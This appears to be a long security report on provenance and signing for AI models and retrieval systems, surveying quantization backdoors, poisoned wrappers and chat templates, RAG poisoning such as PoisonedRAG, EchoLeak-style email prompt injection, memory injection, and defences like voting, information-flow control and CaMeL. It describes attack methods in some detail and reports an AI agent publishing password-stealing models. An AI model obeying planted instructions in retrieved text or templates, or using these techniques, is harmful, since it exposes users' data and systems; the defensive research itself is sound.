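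Defenders can also disrupt the attacker's preparation. When Egashira and colleagues added a small amount of random noise to the weights before quantizing them, the quantized model wrote code about as safe as the original model's. Too much noise made the model perform worse, and the right amount differed tenfold between the two models for which they report it. They found that amount by trial and error, testing for the behaviour the attacker had planted, so a defender who didn't know what to look for would find it harder to choose the right amount.

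*ReQOR* (2026) proposes a repair that does not require this knowledge. The defender runs harmless examples through both versions of the model and corrects the quantized version, using the full-precision one, which still behaves well, as a reference. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) proposes task arithmetic, which adds or subtracts differences between sets of weights. Either repair changes the file, so it would no longer match a standard conversion. For others to reproduce the repair, a volunteer would have to record and sign it as another step, including any random seed.

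Like quantization, fine-tuning done in good faith can have this effect. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) cites an attack in which ordinary fine-tuning activates dormant behaviour in a model that looked harmless. It also cites evidence that fine-tuning on benign data can weaken a model's safety training even without an attacker. A complete and accurate lineage would show that the fine-tuning took place but not how it changed the model's behaviour.

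### Changing the answer without changing the weights

The text a user sees depends on more than the model's weights. Most applications also contain a wrapper script that builds the prompt and formats the model's output, and metadata files with settings that the script reads. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, researchers altered only these files in fifteen deployments, eleven with open models and four with closed ones such as GPT-4o.

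The altered wrapper added a harmless banner to the model's answer only when something hidden in the wrapper matched values in the metadata file. Splitting the condition between two files made it hard to spot by reading either one. Whenever the files matched, the hidden instruction ran, and the banner was visible in 90 to 100 per cent of final outputs, depending on the model. Scores on six of seven standard tasks changed by less than two percentage points, so a company that tested only accuracy could easily miss the alteration. On the seventh task, image captioning, the added words themselves lowered the score.

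The fifteen deployments are weaker evidence than fifteen independent tests would be, because the wrapper acts after the model has finished its answer and so works in much the same way with any model. That a script can alter text before displaying it is also unsurprising. The experiment is more useful as a test of what a signature covers. When the researchers signed the weights and software packages but not the wrapper or metadata, the banner still appeared in 73 to 82 per cent of outputs. The drop should not be attributed to signing, since a signature on the weights has no effect on an unsigned script. The paper attributes success rates below 100 per cent to how the outputs were displayed, parsed and filtered.

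The researchers accept that signing the whole bundle, and verifying it when the application runs, would prevent the attack. They argue this from how signatures work and do not report a separate experiment. That seems reasonable, because any edit to a signed wrapper would change its digest. The protection depends on who signs. It stops a stranger from passing off an edited copy of the laboratory's wrapper as an official release. But the paper also describes developers who copy a wrapper from somebody's demonstration project and connect it to a model they trust. The owner of that project could sign a hostile wrapper, and the signature would be valid.

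The paper proposes a further check for wrappers that people can edit after release. Each time the application runs, it hashes the wrapper, compares the digest with a trusted one and falls back to a neutral display if they differ. It also logs the digest with each answer, so an investigator can later tell which wrapper produced it. To avoid rejecting harmless edits, the check ignores comments and differences in spacing. In Python, however, indentation determines which commands depend on a condition, so an attacker might be able to change what a Python wrapper does without changing its digest. Hashing the exact bytes avoids this problem but means rejecting a few harmless edits.

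Security researchers have also found that a chat template alone can carry a backdoor. The evidence on templates in public repositories belongs with the measurements of model hubs.

### Checking one set of files and loading another

Even a correct check doesn't protect an application that then loads something else. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running models that generate images, video and audio, had several flaws of this kind. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) puts the library's downloads at about 7 million a month. Some models come with their own code, which the library was supposed to run only if the user had explicitly agreed.

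The library first downloaded a model's configuration file and checked whether loading the model would run the model's own code. It then requested the rest of the files. If the owner changed the repository between the two requests, the library could approve a harmless version and run code from a malicious one. In Zaban and Shani's tests, the gap lasted about 0.3 seconds.

An attacker could not reliably hit a chosen victim in that time, but might catch someone by switching a popular repository back and forth. If 10,000 people a day downloaded a model for the first time, spread evenly through the day, an average of about 0.035 of them would be in the gap at any instant, so the attacker would need roughly 29 switches for each expected victim. Repeated switching could attract attention, and people who already had the files on their machines would be safe.

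Other flaws did not depend on timing. In one, the check and the loading step used different rules to decide which files contained custom code, so the library could run a file that the check had ignored. In another, a user could load a model from one repository and its code from a second, but the check covered only the first. When a user loaded a model from a local folder, the library skipped the check.

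Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, the new version applies the check when the library loads the code. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the maintainers advised users who couldn't update at once to inspect local copies for unexpected Python files. Zaban and Shani found a similar timing flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models. If a user had agreed to run a model's code and that code had changed since the first request, the library printed a warning but still ran it.

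The Diffusers safeguard checked for permission, not signatures, but a signature check could fail in the same way. If the insurer's engineer verifies a model on the hub and her application then downloads it again, the application runs a copy she hasn't verified. She could avoid this by downloading the model once and loading the copy she verified. Even then, somebody with access to the folder might alter the copy after the check. OSV's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes this timing problem in Diffusers, which validates files and later loads them from a stored folder that can change.

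Pinning a revision, which means always requesting one fixed version of the repository, would ensure that both downloads get the same files. It would not have stopped the library from running a file that the check had ignored, because the pinned version could include that file. A signature on the main repository also would not cover code fetched from a second one. The engineer needs a rule that the application runs only code listed in a manifest she has verified.

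### Which failures wider signing would mend

Wider signing here means that the laboratory signs every file in its release, and that people who convert or modify models sign the resulting models and the inputs they used.

| Failure | Would wider signing mend it? | What else the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger edits a template, wrapper or settings file | Yes | A check when the application runs |
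| A stranger alters the original weights before conversion | Yes | A converter who checks the laboratory's signature first |
| The converter plants a backdoor | Only in part | An independent rebuild that must match exactly |
| The converter chooses harmful calibration data | No, though it preserves the evidence | Someone to examine the data or test the result |
| The signed weights turn harmful when quantized | No | Tests or repair of the quantized model |
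| A publisher signs a hostile wrapper | No | A review of the code, or a different publisher |
| The application loads files that nobody checked | No | A loader that accepts only verified files |

The insurer can avoid some of these problems by relying on fewer people. If the laboratory published and signed its own quantized copies, the ordinary signature check would work on the file the insurer runs, and nobody would need to rebuild it. The insurer could also download the signed full-precision weights and quantize them itself. This would take more storage and computing than downloading a finished copy, but it would remove the volunteer from the chain. Quantizing the weights itself would not protect the insurer against weights prepared to turn harmful when quantized, because it would still be performing the step that makes them harmful.

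A laboratory can sign a few popular quantized versions, but it cannot sign every model that others fine-tune or merge, or anticipate every adapter. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* is about a disguised adapter that takes over a trusted model. The laboratory's signature on the base model could remain valid during the attack. Extending signing to these derivatives means accepting signatures from more people, including fine-tuners and adapter makers about whom the insurer may know very little.

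## Experiments with retrieval systems that read untrusted text

Even if the insurer avoids all these problems and loads exactly the files the laboratory signed, its claims assistant will still base its answers on letters, invoices and reports that nobody at the laboratory has seen.

### How a document reaches the model

A RAG system searches a store of text. An engineer usually splits the documents into passages of perhaps 100 words and runs each one through an embedding model, which turns it into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts about similar things get similar vectors. When somebody asks a question, the system turns it into a vector too, scores each passage by how similar its vector is to the question's, and takes the k highest-scoring passages. It then pastes these into the prompt with the question and an instruction to answer from them.

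A common score is the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. If the question "Am I covered for storm damage to a parked car?" has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and the insurer's storm rules have (0.9, 0.4), the score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96. A page on parking fines at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.62, and one on travel insurance at (0.3, 0.1) scores 0.30. With k = 2, the model gets the storm rules and the page on parking fines.

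The insurer can sign the embedding model, the language model, the prompt template and the search software, and check every signature when the service starts. A claimant's letter enters the index after these checks, perhaps minutes before an employee asks about it. An assistant that searches the web fetches its text only after it receives the question.

Retrieved text can also change how the model behaves. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, cites findings that retrieval can make models refuse less often and rely more on outside evidence than on their own safety policies. Testing the signed model alone may therefore be a poor way to predict how it behaves when given retrieved documents.

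### Five passages among millions

An attacker who can add text to the store can plant an instruction or a false statement. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) studied false statements. Their attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, for example that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. In the harder version of the attack, he knows the exact question and can add five passages to the store, but he cannot read the store, query the language model or inspect the embedding model.

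Each planted passage began with the question, followed by about 30 words of invented text supporting the wrong answer. Repeating the question gets the passage retrieved. In the toy example, a passage with the same vector as the question would score 1.0 and rank above the real storm rules.

The table shows results with PaLM 2, the default model, on 100 questions from each of three standard collections. An attack succeeded if the model's answer contained the attacker's answer.

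| Question set | Passages in the store | Correct answers without an attack | Attack success | Attack success when the question was reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% | 87% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% | 93% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% | 79% |

The attack's success rate ranged from 88 to 99 per cent across eight language models, including GPT-4, and was at least 94 per cent on a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Agents that could search several times before answering resisted it better, but it still worked on 52 to 72 per cent of questions.

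Five planted passages are only about 0.0002 per cent of the smallest store, but the system retrieved just five passages for each question, and on Natural Questions 96 per cent of those were the attacker's. The model was usually answering from planted text alone, which makes the attack's success less surprising. More strikingly, the attack still succeeded on 41 per cent of the HotpotQA questions when Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 passages, of which only about a tenth were planted.

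Simple filters did little against the planted passages. Removing exact duplicates had no effect, because a language model had worded each fake differently. The fakes were also fluent, so a perplexity filter strict enough to catch them would have discarded a large share of the genuine passages too. Monitoring overall accuracy wouldn't have exposed the attack either, because the planted passages were retrieved for 0.3 per cent of 1,000 unrelated questions and changed none of the answers.

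Later tests suggest that the original setup somewhat favored the attacker. Many real systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the question and each candidate passage together and reorders the results. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) found that many existing attacks weaken substantially at this step and are sensitive to how the system splits documents into passages. An attack they designed to account for both reranking and splitting did much better. Reranking therefore makes attacks harder only until attackers adapt to it.

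Other researchers have tested attacks under harder conditions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one planted passage per question and still reports better results than earlier attacks. *MIRAGE* (2025) presents an attack that doesn't require knowing the question, and tests it on biomedical, financial and news collections in which many genuine passages compete with the planted one. But some newer tests are less realistic than the original. The main experiment in *ToxicRAG* (2026) indexes only 115 to 127 of the 2.7 million genuine passages in Natural Questions, though a separate experiment adds more.

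Researchers have also replaced PaLM 2 with newer models. *InceptionRAG* (2026) uses Gemini 2.0 Flash by default and adds Grok 4 Fast and Qwen 3.5 Plus, while *MIRAGE* includes Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models are all smaller or older than the leading models of late 2026, so the success rates reported in 2024 may not hold for the best current systems.

The success rate can mislead because an answer that mentions the attacker's claim in order to reject it can count as a success for the attacker. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without poison, and with and without a defence. Defences stopped some attacks but also produced the attacker's answer where it would not otherwise have appeared. Which defence looked best depended on how the researchers scored the answers.

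### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that they could steal data from a company by sending one of its employees an email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from an employee's mail and files. The email looked like ordinary business text but contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked a question, Copilot could retrieve the email alongside confidential documents, follow the instructions, and put details from those documents into its answer in a form that sent them to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

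The email got past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the researchers published in June, and reported no known attacks on customers. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when connected to Gmail, which OpenAI fixed that August.

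EchoLeak is good evidence that this route works against a widely used product, but it doesn't show how often criminals use it. Fixing individual flaws has not prevented new attacks of this kind. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the same research team, now at Cato Networks, disclosed three more in December 2026. Microsoft's filter failed to stop these too. Microsoft has patched all three, and Cato knew of no affected customers.

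Provenance is more relevant here than model signing. A mail system normally records whether a message came from outside the company, so this email could probably have been treated differently. Reddy and Gujral suggest marking outside text with tags and telling the model never to follow instructions between them. This makes the boundary clearer but still depends on the model following that rule. They also mention reports that Microsoft now lets companies stop Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. Excluding those messages is a stronger defence, but it prevents Copilot from answering questions about what a customer wrote.

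### A company handbook and the open web

The strictest use of provenance is to search only documents that somebody has approved. For example, an assistant might answer employees' questions from a handbook of 10,000 documents. An approved author signs each document, the indexing program rejects anything without a valid signature, and the only other text the assistant receives is the employee's question. The company can then vouch for every document the assistant retrieves.

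An attacker might skip the documents and alter the index, so the company should protect that as well. *VectorSmuggle* (2026) proposes signing the vectors and reports that they previously had no provenance scheme. Companies would probably have to build much of this themselves. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined retrieval services from four cloud vendors and found that none offers cryptographic provenance for stored documents. The services can cite sources, but the citations are the model's own attributions and are not tamper-evident.

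An outsider without a signing key cannot plant a passage in a store that accepts only signed passages, so PoisonedRAG's malicious passages and an EchoLeak email would both be kept out. This conclusion comes from how signatures work and not from an experiment, but the reasoning is as strong as it is for signed model files. However, the assistant can use only what the company has approved, so it can't read a claimant's letter, and it will give outdated answers if approval is slow.

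When an assistant searches the open web, recording each page's address does not establish that its text is trustworthy. Suppose the company running the assistant keeps a list of publishers it trusts, and three of the ten passages retrieved for a typical question come from them. The company can vouch for only those three, and only in the sense that it chose their publishers. For an obscure question, all ten passages could easily come from publishers not on the list.

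One unvetted page can do lasting damage if the assistant has a memory. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* describes a set of Copilot flaws, called CoSnitch, that allowed a web page to plant instructions in the user's stored memory when Copilot summarised the page. The instructions survived a password change. Microsoft has since fixed the flaws.

The handbook is vulnerable through its authors. Suppose it has 100 authors, each responsible for 100 documents, and an attacker takes over one author's account. He adds five false documents about which bank account to use when paying suppliers, and signs them with the author's real identity. They make up 0.05 per cent of the store, but if they match the question closely, they can fill all five places in the prompt. This is much like the PoisonedRAG experiment, except that each false passage has a valid signature. Employees may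 also trust the answer more because they know that the company approves everything in the handbook. *Beyond the Document* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions from signed packages of documents, acknowledges that injection through retrieved evidence remains a threat.

The author need not be malicious or hacked. He might paste in a supplier's brochure that contains hidden instructions, and then sign the page.

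Provenance still helps the company much more than it helps the web assistant. As with models, the company can require a second signature. It can also limit each author to certain subjects, so that an attacker who steals a canteen worker's account can't change the payment rules. Once somebody notices the fraud, the company can use the provenance record to narrow its search to the 105 documents under that author's name, about 1 per cent of the store. On the open web, the attacker could be anybody and may have other pages that nobody has linked to them.

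### Ranking by source

A system that has to read unvetted text can still prefer some sources to others. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's similarity score by a weight for its type of source:

score = similarity × source weight.

They chose the weights by judgement, giving 0.95 to peer-reviewed papers, 0.40 to user posts and 0.30 to AI-written text. A misleading user post with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.36, which is lower than the 0.475 for a peer-reviewed paper with a similarity of only 0.5.

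They tested this with ten questions on 120 health documents, ten of which they had written to mislead. Misleading documents took up 16 of the 50 top-five places (32 per cent) under ordinary ranking and 14 (28 per cent) with the weights. The published breakdown shows that, even with the weights, every question had at least one misleading document in its top five, and results got worse for two questions. The share of relevant results rose from 48 to 72 per cent, so the method didn't make the system less useful in this test. With ten questions and no significance test, all of these figures are uncertain.

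False labels are a more serious problem. If a user can label their own post peer-reviewed, its score rises from 0.36 to 0.855. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon found that documents with forged labels were harder to keep out. Signatures could help, because a journal's signature is much harder to fake than a text field. *TrustRAG* (2026) proposes a similar system, in which independently verified credibility scores affect the ranking and each answer comes with a record that anyone can check. But most web pages have no such signature, so a strict rule would lower the ranking of nearly every page, including honest pages by people without credentials.

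A system can also learn from experience how much weight to give each source. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) estimates how reliable each source is, searches the sources separately and gives the more reliable ones more weight in the answer. This should work against a source that is often wrong, but it is less suited to an attacker who publishes accurate pages for a year and then one false one. It would not help in the handbook example, because the stolen account belongs to a trusted author.

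### Voting over separate passages

A different approach tries to limit how much any one passage can affect the answer, on the assumption that the system can't tell which passages are bad. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question several times, each time from a different passage or small group of passages. The program then combines the answers.

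One version counts keywords. The program keeps a word if the number of answers containing it is at least

min(0.2 × n, 3),

where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". Suppose the question is about the world's highest mountain and the model answers from ten passages. The threshold is 2. If one passage is a fake that names Mount Fuji, "Fuji" appears once and the program drops it. "Everest" appears nine times and stays. The model then writes a final answer from the surviving keywords, without seeing the passages again.

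Because one passage can add at most one to any count, Xiang and colleagues could work out every set of keywords that a single bad passage might produce. If the final answer is right in all those cases, they can guarantee it against any attack that controls one of ten passages. They could guarantee the answers to 69 to 71 per cent of multiple-choice news questions and 26 to 38 per cent of questions with short written answers.

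Those are minimums, and the system did better against actual attacks. With the defence, PoisonedRAG passages and planted instructions succeeded in at most 15 per cent of cases, while planted instructions could succeed more than 90 per cent of the time without it. The defence usually lowered accuracy only slightly on short answers, by at most 7 percentage points, but generated biographies lost more quality in some settings. The model also has to run once for each passage or group. The tested models are now old, but the guarantee depends mostly on counting, so the approach should also work with newer ones.

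The guarantee does not cover an attacker who controls several passages. If five of the ten passages name Mount Fuji, "Fuji" easily passes the threshold. In the main PoisonedRAG setup, the attacker supplied almost everything the system retrieved, so no voting method could recover the correct answer. Xiang and colleagues accept that their defence makes sense only if useful passages outnumber malicious ones.

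Provenance could help by making the votes more independent. A system that knows five passages came from one website can count them as a single vote. An attacker can respond by spreading passages over several sites, which is cheap if he buys expired domains. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) uses reliability scores to decide which passages to sample, while keeping a guarantee that holds with high probability. The benefit depends on where the scores come from. Xiang and colleagues deliberately ignored search rank and dates because attackers can manipulate them. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) changes the model's attention mechanism instead, and reports better accuracy and fewer successful attacks than with standard attention.

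Voting works better on the open web than on the handbook. Hundreds of sites give the height of Mount Everest, but a company may state its payment rules in only one document. If an attacker alters that document, the system has no other documents with the correct rules to outvote it.

### Labels that limit what text can trigger

The defences described so far are meant to keep the answer correct. An agent, a model that can use tools such as email or a payment system, also needs protection against instructions that make it take harmful actions. Information-flow control labels data, keeps the labels attached as the data moves through a program, and uses them to decide what the program may do, so the software checks provenance while it runs.

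*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind built at Microsoft. FIDES labels data with whether an outsider could have influenced it and who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result carries the restrictions of every source, so a summary of a trusted report and a stranger's email is labeled untrusted. If Ana and Ben may read one file and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read text based on both.

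Before each important action, ordinary program code compares the labels with a policy. If a stranger's email has entered the agent's working text, the policy can forbid the agent from sending mail outside the company. The email may still fool the model, but the program blocks the model's request to send mail. To avoid blocking everything, FIDES can keep untrusted text in a variable that the main model doesn't read. A second model without tools can extract a limited answer from that text, such as a date.

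Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted instructions. FIDES stopped every attack when it used suitable policies, but attacks got through when the policies were switched off. With the policies on, it completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more when both used the o1 reasoning model. Without policies, its extra machinery reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3 per cent.

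CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is stricter about what the main model reads. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains the design. One model sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, but cannot instruct the first. An interpreter runs the plan, tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks a policy at each tool call.

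The insurer could ask such an agent to read a claimant's letter, extract the amount, compare it with the garage's estimate and write a summary. If the letter contains an instruction to pay the claim at once, the agent can't add that step, because it fixed the plan before reading the letter. The claimant can still affect the amount that the second model extracts.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces the original figures for CaMeL, and *SecureClaw* (2026), *Agent-Sentry* (2026) and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) report new runs of it.

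| Source of the figures | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original results, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 963 | 1% (travel) to 54% (office work) |
| Original results, o4-mini | 1 of 963 | 63% (banking) to 81% (office work) |
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| *Agent-Sentry* | 0.7% | 31% |
| *The LLMbda Calculus* | Not comparable | 18 of 48 (38%) |

The groups used different models, tasks and settings, and the three new runs come from papers that promote rival systems. The groups still found that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks but can fail at many ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw*'s own system completed 59 of the same 97 tasks.

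Much of the difficulty comes from planning before reading the untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that the planning model must know the format of each tool's output in advance, which it considers a modest, one-time job for developers. Open-ended tasks pose a harder problem. *Agent-Sentry* found that CaMeL completed none of the simulated GitHub, shopping and daily-life tasks, because the planner couldn't lay out all the steps beforehand. A request to "do whatever this email asks" has the same problem, since the plan depends on the untrusted text.

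Strict policies also block legitimate work. *The LLMbda Calculus* recovers some of the blocked tasks through endorsement, in which a program marks specific untrusted data as acceptable after a defined check. Endorsement gives up some security, and the paper's experiments measure how much.

Labels can also miss some of the ways one text influences another. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested this on 400 scenarios, including ones where untrusted text affects a decision without any of its words reappearing. It scored systems by F1, which combines the share of real influences a system finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its own tool scored 0.928 and a FIDES-style system scored 0.522. The researchers wrote the test and designed their tool for these cases, and the tool examines records after the event instead of blocking actions. Even so, the large gap suggests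 that a perfect score on AgentDojo doesn't mean the labels catch every influence.

Labels also do not make an answer true. The assistant may follow every rule and still repeat a false figure from a web page to an employee, who might then make the payment that the assistant was forbidden to make.

Signatures and labels can work together. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that signed documentation from an authenticated maintainer might justify looser restrictions on what an agent does with it. An agent could then act on instructions in the signed handbook while treating a claimant's letter only as information. That would restore some of the usefulness lost to strict labels. It would also make the handbook authors' accounts more valuable to an attacker, who could use a stolen account to make the agent act on his instructions as well as give false answers.

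## Measurements of public model hubs

The insurer can check the laboratory's signature only if the laboratory made one. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) provides the most complete count of how often publishers sign, using data for 2023. It compares Hugging Face with three sites that distribute ordinary software: Maven Central for Java packages, PyPI for Python packages, and Docker Hub for container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run.

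| Site | What publishers sign | Share signed in 2023 | Share of those signatures that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Package files | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Image versions | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Package files | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | Commits (saved changes to a repository) | 0.1% | 23.9% |

The Hugging Face models in the study had 2.02 million commits that year. Their publishers signed about 1,240 of those commits, and only 296 of the signatures were valid, or about one valid signature per 6,800 commits.

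A valid commit signature also gives less assurance than a signed manifest, because it covers only one change and the same model can have both signed and unsigned commits. Hugging Face doesn't publish its users' keys, so Schorlemmer and colleagues relied on the site's own "verified" mark and couldn't tell why the other signatures failed. Some may be genuine signatures by people who never gave the site their key.

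The Purdue University researchers wanted to follow signing habits over time, so they counted only projects with at least five versions. For Hugging Face, that meant at least five commits, which left 128,338 of about 560,000 models. Models uploaded once and never updated are mostly missing, and their owners probably signed even less.

For the Maven figure, Schorlemmer and colleagues counted a signature as failed if its key had expired by the time they checked, even if the key was valid when the publisher used it. Expired keys explain more than half of Maven's failures. But 16.8 per cent of the Maven files with expired keys carried signatures that were never valid, because the publisher made them after the expiry date.

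### What moved the signing rates

Maven Central has required signatures since 2005, which most likely explains its 97 per cent signing rate. PyPI used the same kind of signature but left it optional. In March 2018 it removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing, and the signing rate fell. Docker Hub's site began showing more about where images came from in September 2019, and signing there rose from the start of 2020.

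Schorlemmer and colleagues compared these changes with events that might have prompted people to sign. A break-in at Docker Hub in April 2019 forced more than 100,000 users to secure their accounts, but the big rise in signing came about nine months later, after the site's redesign. The SolarWinds attack of December 2020 led to a US executive order and new government guidance, but the researchers found no significant change in signing at Maven, PyPI or Docker Hub afterwards.

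The finding of "no significant change" depends on a strict threshold, a p-value below 0.01. The adjusted value was 0.021 for Docker Hub after its own break-in and for both Maven and Docker Hub after SolarWinds, so all three changes would be significant at the common threshold of 0.05. The test also showed a significant change at Docker Hub after PyPI's 2018 decision, which had nothing to do with Docker Hub, so it can evidently pick up unrelated drift. It is safer to conclude that news of attacks had little effect than that it had none. The difference between Maven and the other sites is far too large for these doubts to matter.

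Signing also seems to be a habit. On Hugging Face, the chance that a commit was signed rose from 0.07 per cent to 15.1 per cent if somebody had signed an earlier commit in the same model. Schorlemmer and colleagues take this as evidence that the hard part is starting to sign. It could also mean that a few careful people sign often and everyone else never does.

Hugging Face had too few signatures for the before-and-after tests, so the findings about policy apply to it only by analogy. The study notes that many of its publishers are academics with little incentive to follow secure engineering practice. I still expect a rule to work better there than another warning, because publishers would have to sign their models to upload them. Maven's experience suggests that such a rule would also produce many badly managed keys. Docker Hub's signing tool avoids this by blocking malformed signatures,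 but at the time of the study no registry both had such a tool and required signing.

### Signing in late 2026

The big software registries have since made attestations automatic for many projects. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes how PyPI and npm, the main registry for JavaScript, let a build service publish a package with a short-lived credential instead of a stored password. Projects that publish to npm this way have produced a provenance record by default since July 2025, and PyPI's standard publishing tool on GitHub also produces one by default. PyPI's record is less detailed than npm's because it names the workflow that uploaded a file but doesn't give a full SLSA account of the build.

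Model hubs are further behind. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue with OMS, and it calls itself the first major hub to offer this. Other companies' models in the catalogue are not necessarily signed.

OpenSSF, the foundation behind OMS, lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated the format, but describes the work there as a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop OMS, also calls it a prototype. Neither says how many models have been signed. Automatic signing would remove the effort that discourages people from signing. But if the hub holds the signing key, users have to trust the hub, which CoSAI hoped signing would make unnecessary.

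On Hugging Face, a publisher can upload a signature file beside the weights, but the site does not appear to require one. The 2023 count there covered only commits, so it would not have included such files, and nobody seems to have repeated it. There is no good figure for individual developers.

The share of downloads that carry a valid signature would be a better measure of protection than a new count of signed models. If ten large laboratories signed all their releases, they would add perhaps a few hundred signed models to a hub with millions, but those models might account for a large share of downloads.

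Few users would check the signatures anyway. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares thirteen ways of saving and loading models in five popular frameworks, including PyTorch and TensorFlow. The protections it lists restrict what a file may contain or what code it may run, and none checks signatures. The comparison leaves out Transformers and llama.cpp, but there is no sign that either verifies signatures by default. Users still have to check signatures manually, even for models from NVIDIA's catalogue.

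*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* looked for provenance checks in developers' own code. It analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 GitHub repositories, all referring to models that a scanner had flagged, and found no such check in any recurring pattern of use. This result is consistent with the rest of the evidence, although a search for recurring patterns could miss a rare check, and a company might verify models in its deployment system instead.

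### What attackers upload

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. On 7 May, researchers found a fake version from an account named Open-OSS near the top of Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attacker copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word but told users to run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole browser passwords, session cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

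The malicious function's name suggested a checksum test, but the function fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it. The attacker could change that command without touching the repository, so a signature or pinned revision would have stayed valid.

The repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes these numbers were almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names in one of two machine-generated patterns. Nobody knows how many people ran the script. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with nearly the same script under another account. It found them through shared followers and code, so it could easily have missed a campaign that shared neither.

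In a wider search in November, a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories and found five malicious GGUF models still online (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). That is about one repository in 650,000.

Two of the five contained a remote-access program for Windows, hidden after the weights. Programs such as llama.cpp read only the parts of the file listed in its header, so the extra bytes did nothing when the model loaded. On 26 November the attacker rewrote both chat templates to instruct the model to begin every answer with a command that would unpack the hidden program if the user copied and ran it. The other campaign used a template that inserted a fake system instruction when a trigger phrase appeared, directing any agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

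Both campaigns used methods that researchers had already demonstrated in the laboratory. Düzgün credits the company Pillar Security with showing in July 2025 that instructions can be hidden in GGUF templates. He also cites a later test by Fogel and colleagues on 18 models and four programs for running them.

The "2400+ victims" in the title are 2,428 downloads, and Düzgün notes that one person can download a model more than once. To be infected, a user also had to run the printed command or give an agent access to a command line, and anyone who downloaded one of the first two models before 26 November got a template that didn't yet print the command. However, the total leaves out models that Hugging Face had already removed, and a search for suspicious templates and hidden bytes cannot find a backdoor trained into the weights. Düzgün also publishes a tool for detecting these files, which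 is a reason for someone else to repeat the scan.

The same week, the security company JFrog caught an AI agent publishing malicious models. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings. The agent uploaded a fake fine-tuned Llama model that stole passwords and keys from any machine that loaded it. Fourteen seconds later, the agent tested the model on its own machine and sent its own keys to a public repository. Five hours after that, it published a second model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning.

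Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories that day. Two contained working attacks, nine contained malformed test files, and the other two seem to have been meant to store stolen data. JFrog found no data from real victims in them, though a victim whose network blocked the upload would have left no trace there.

### Scanners and safer formats

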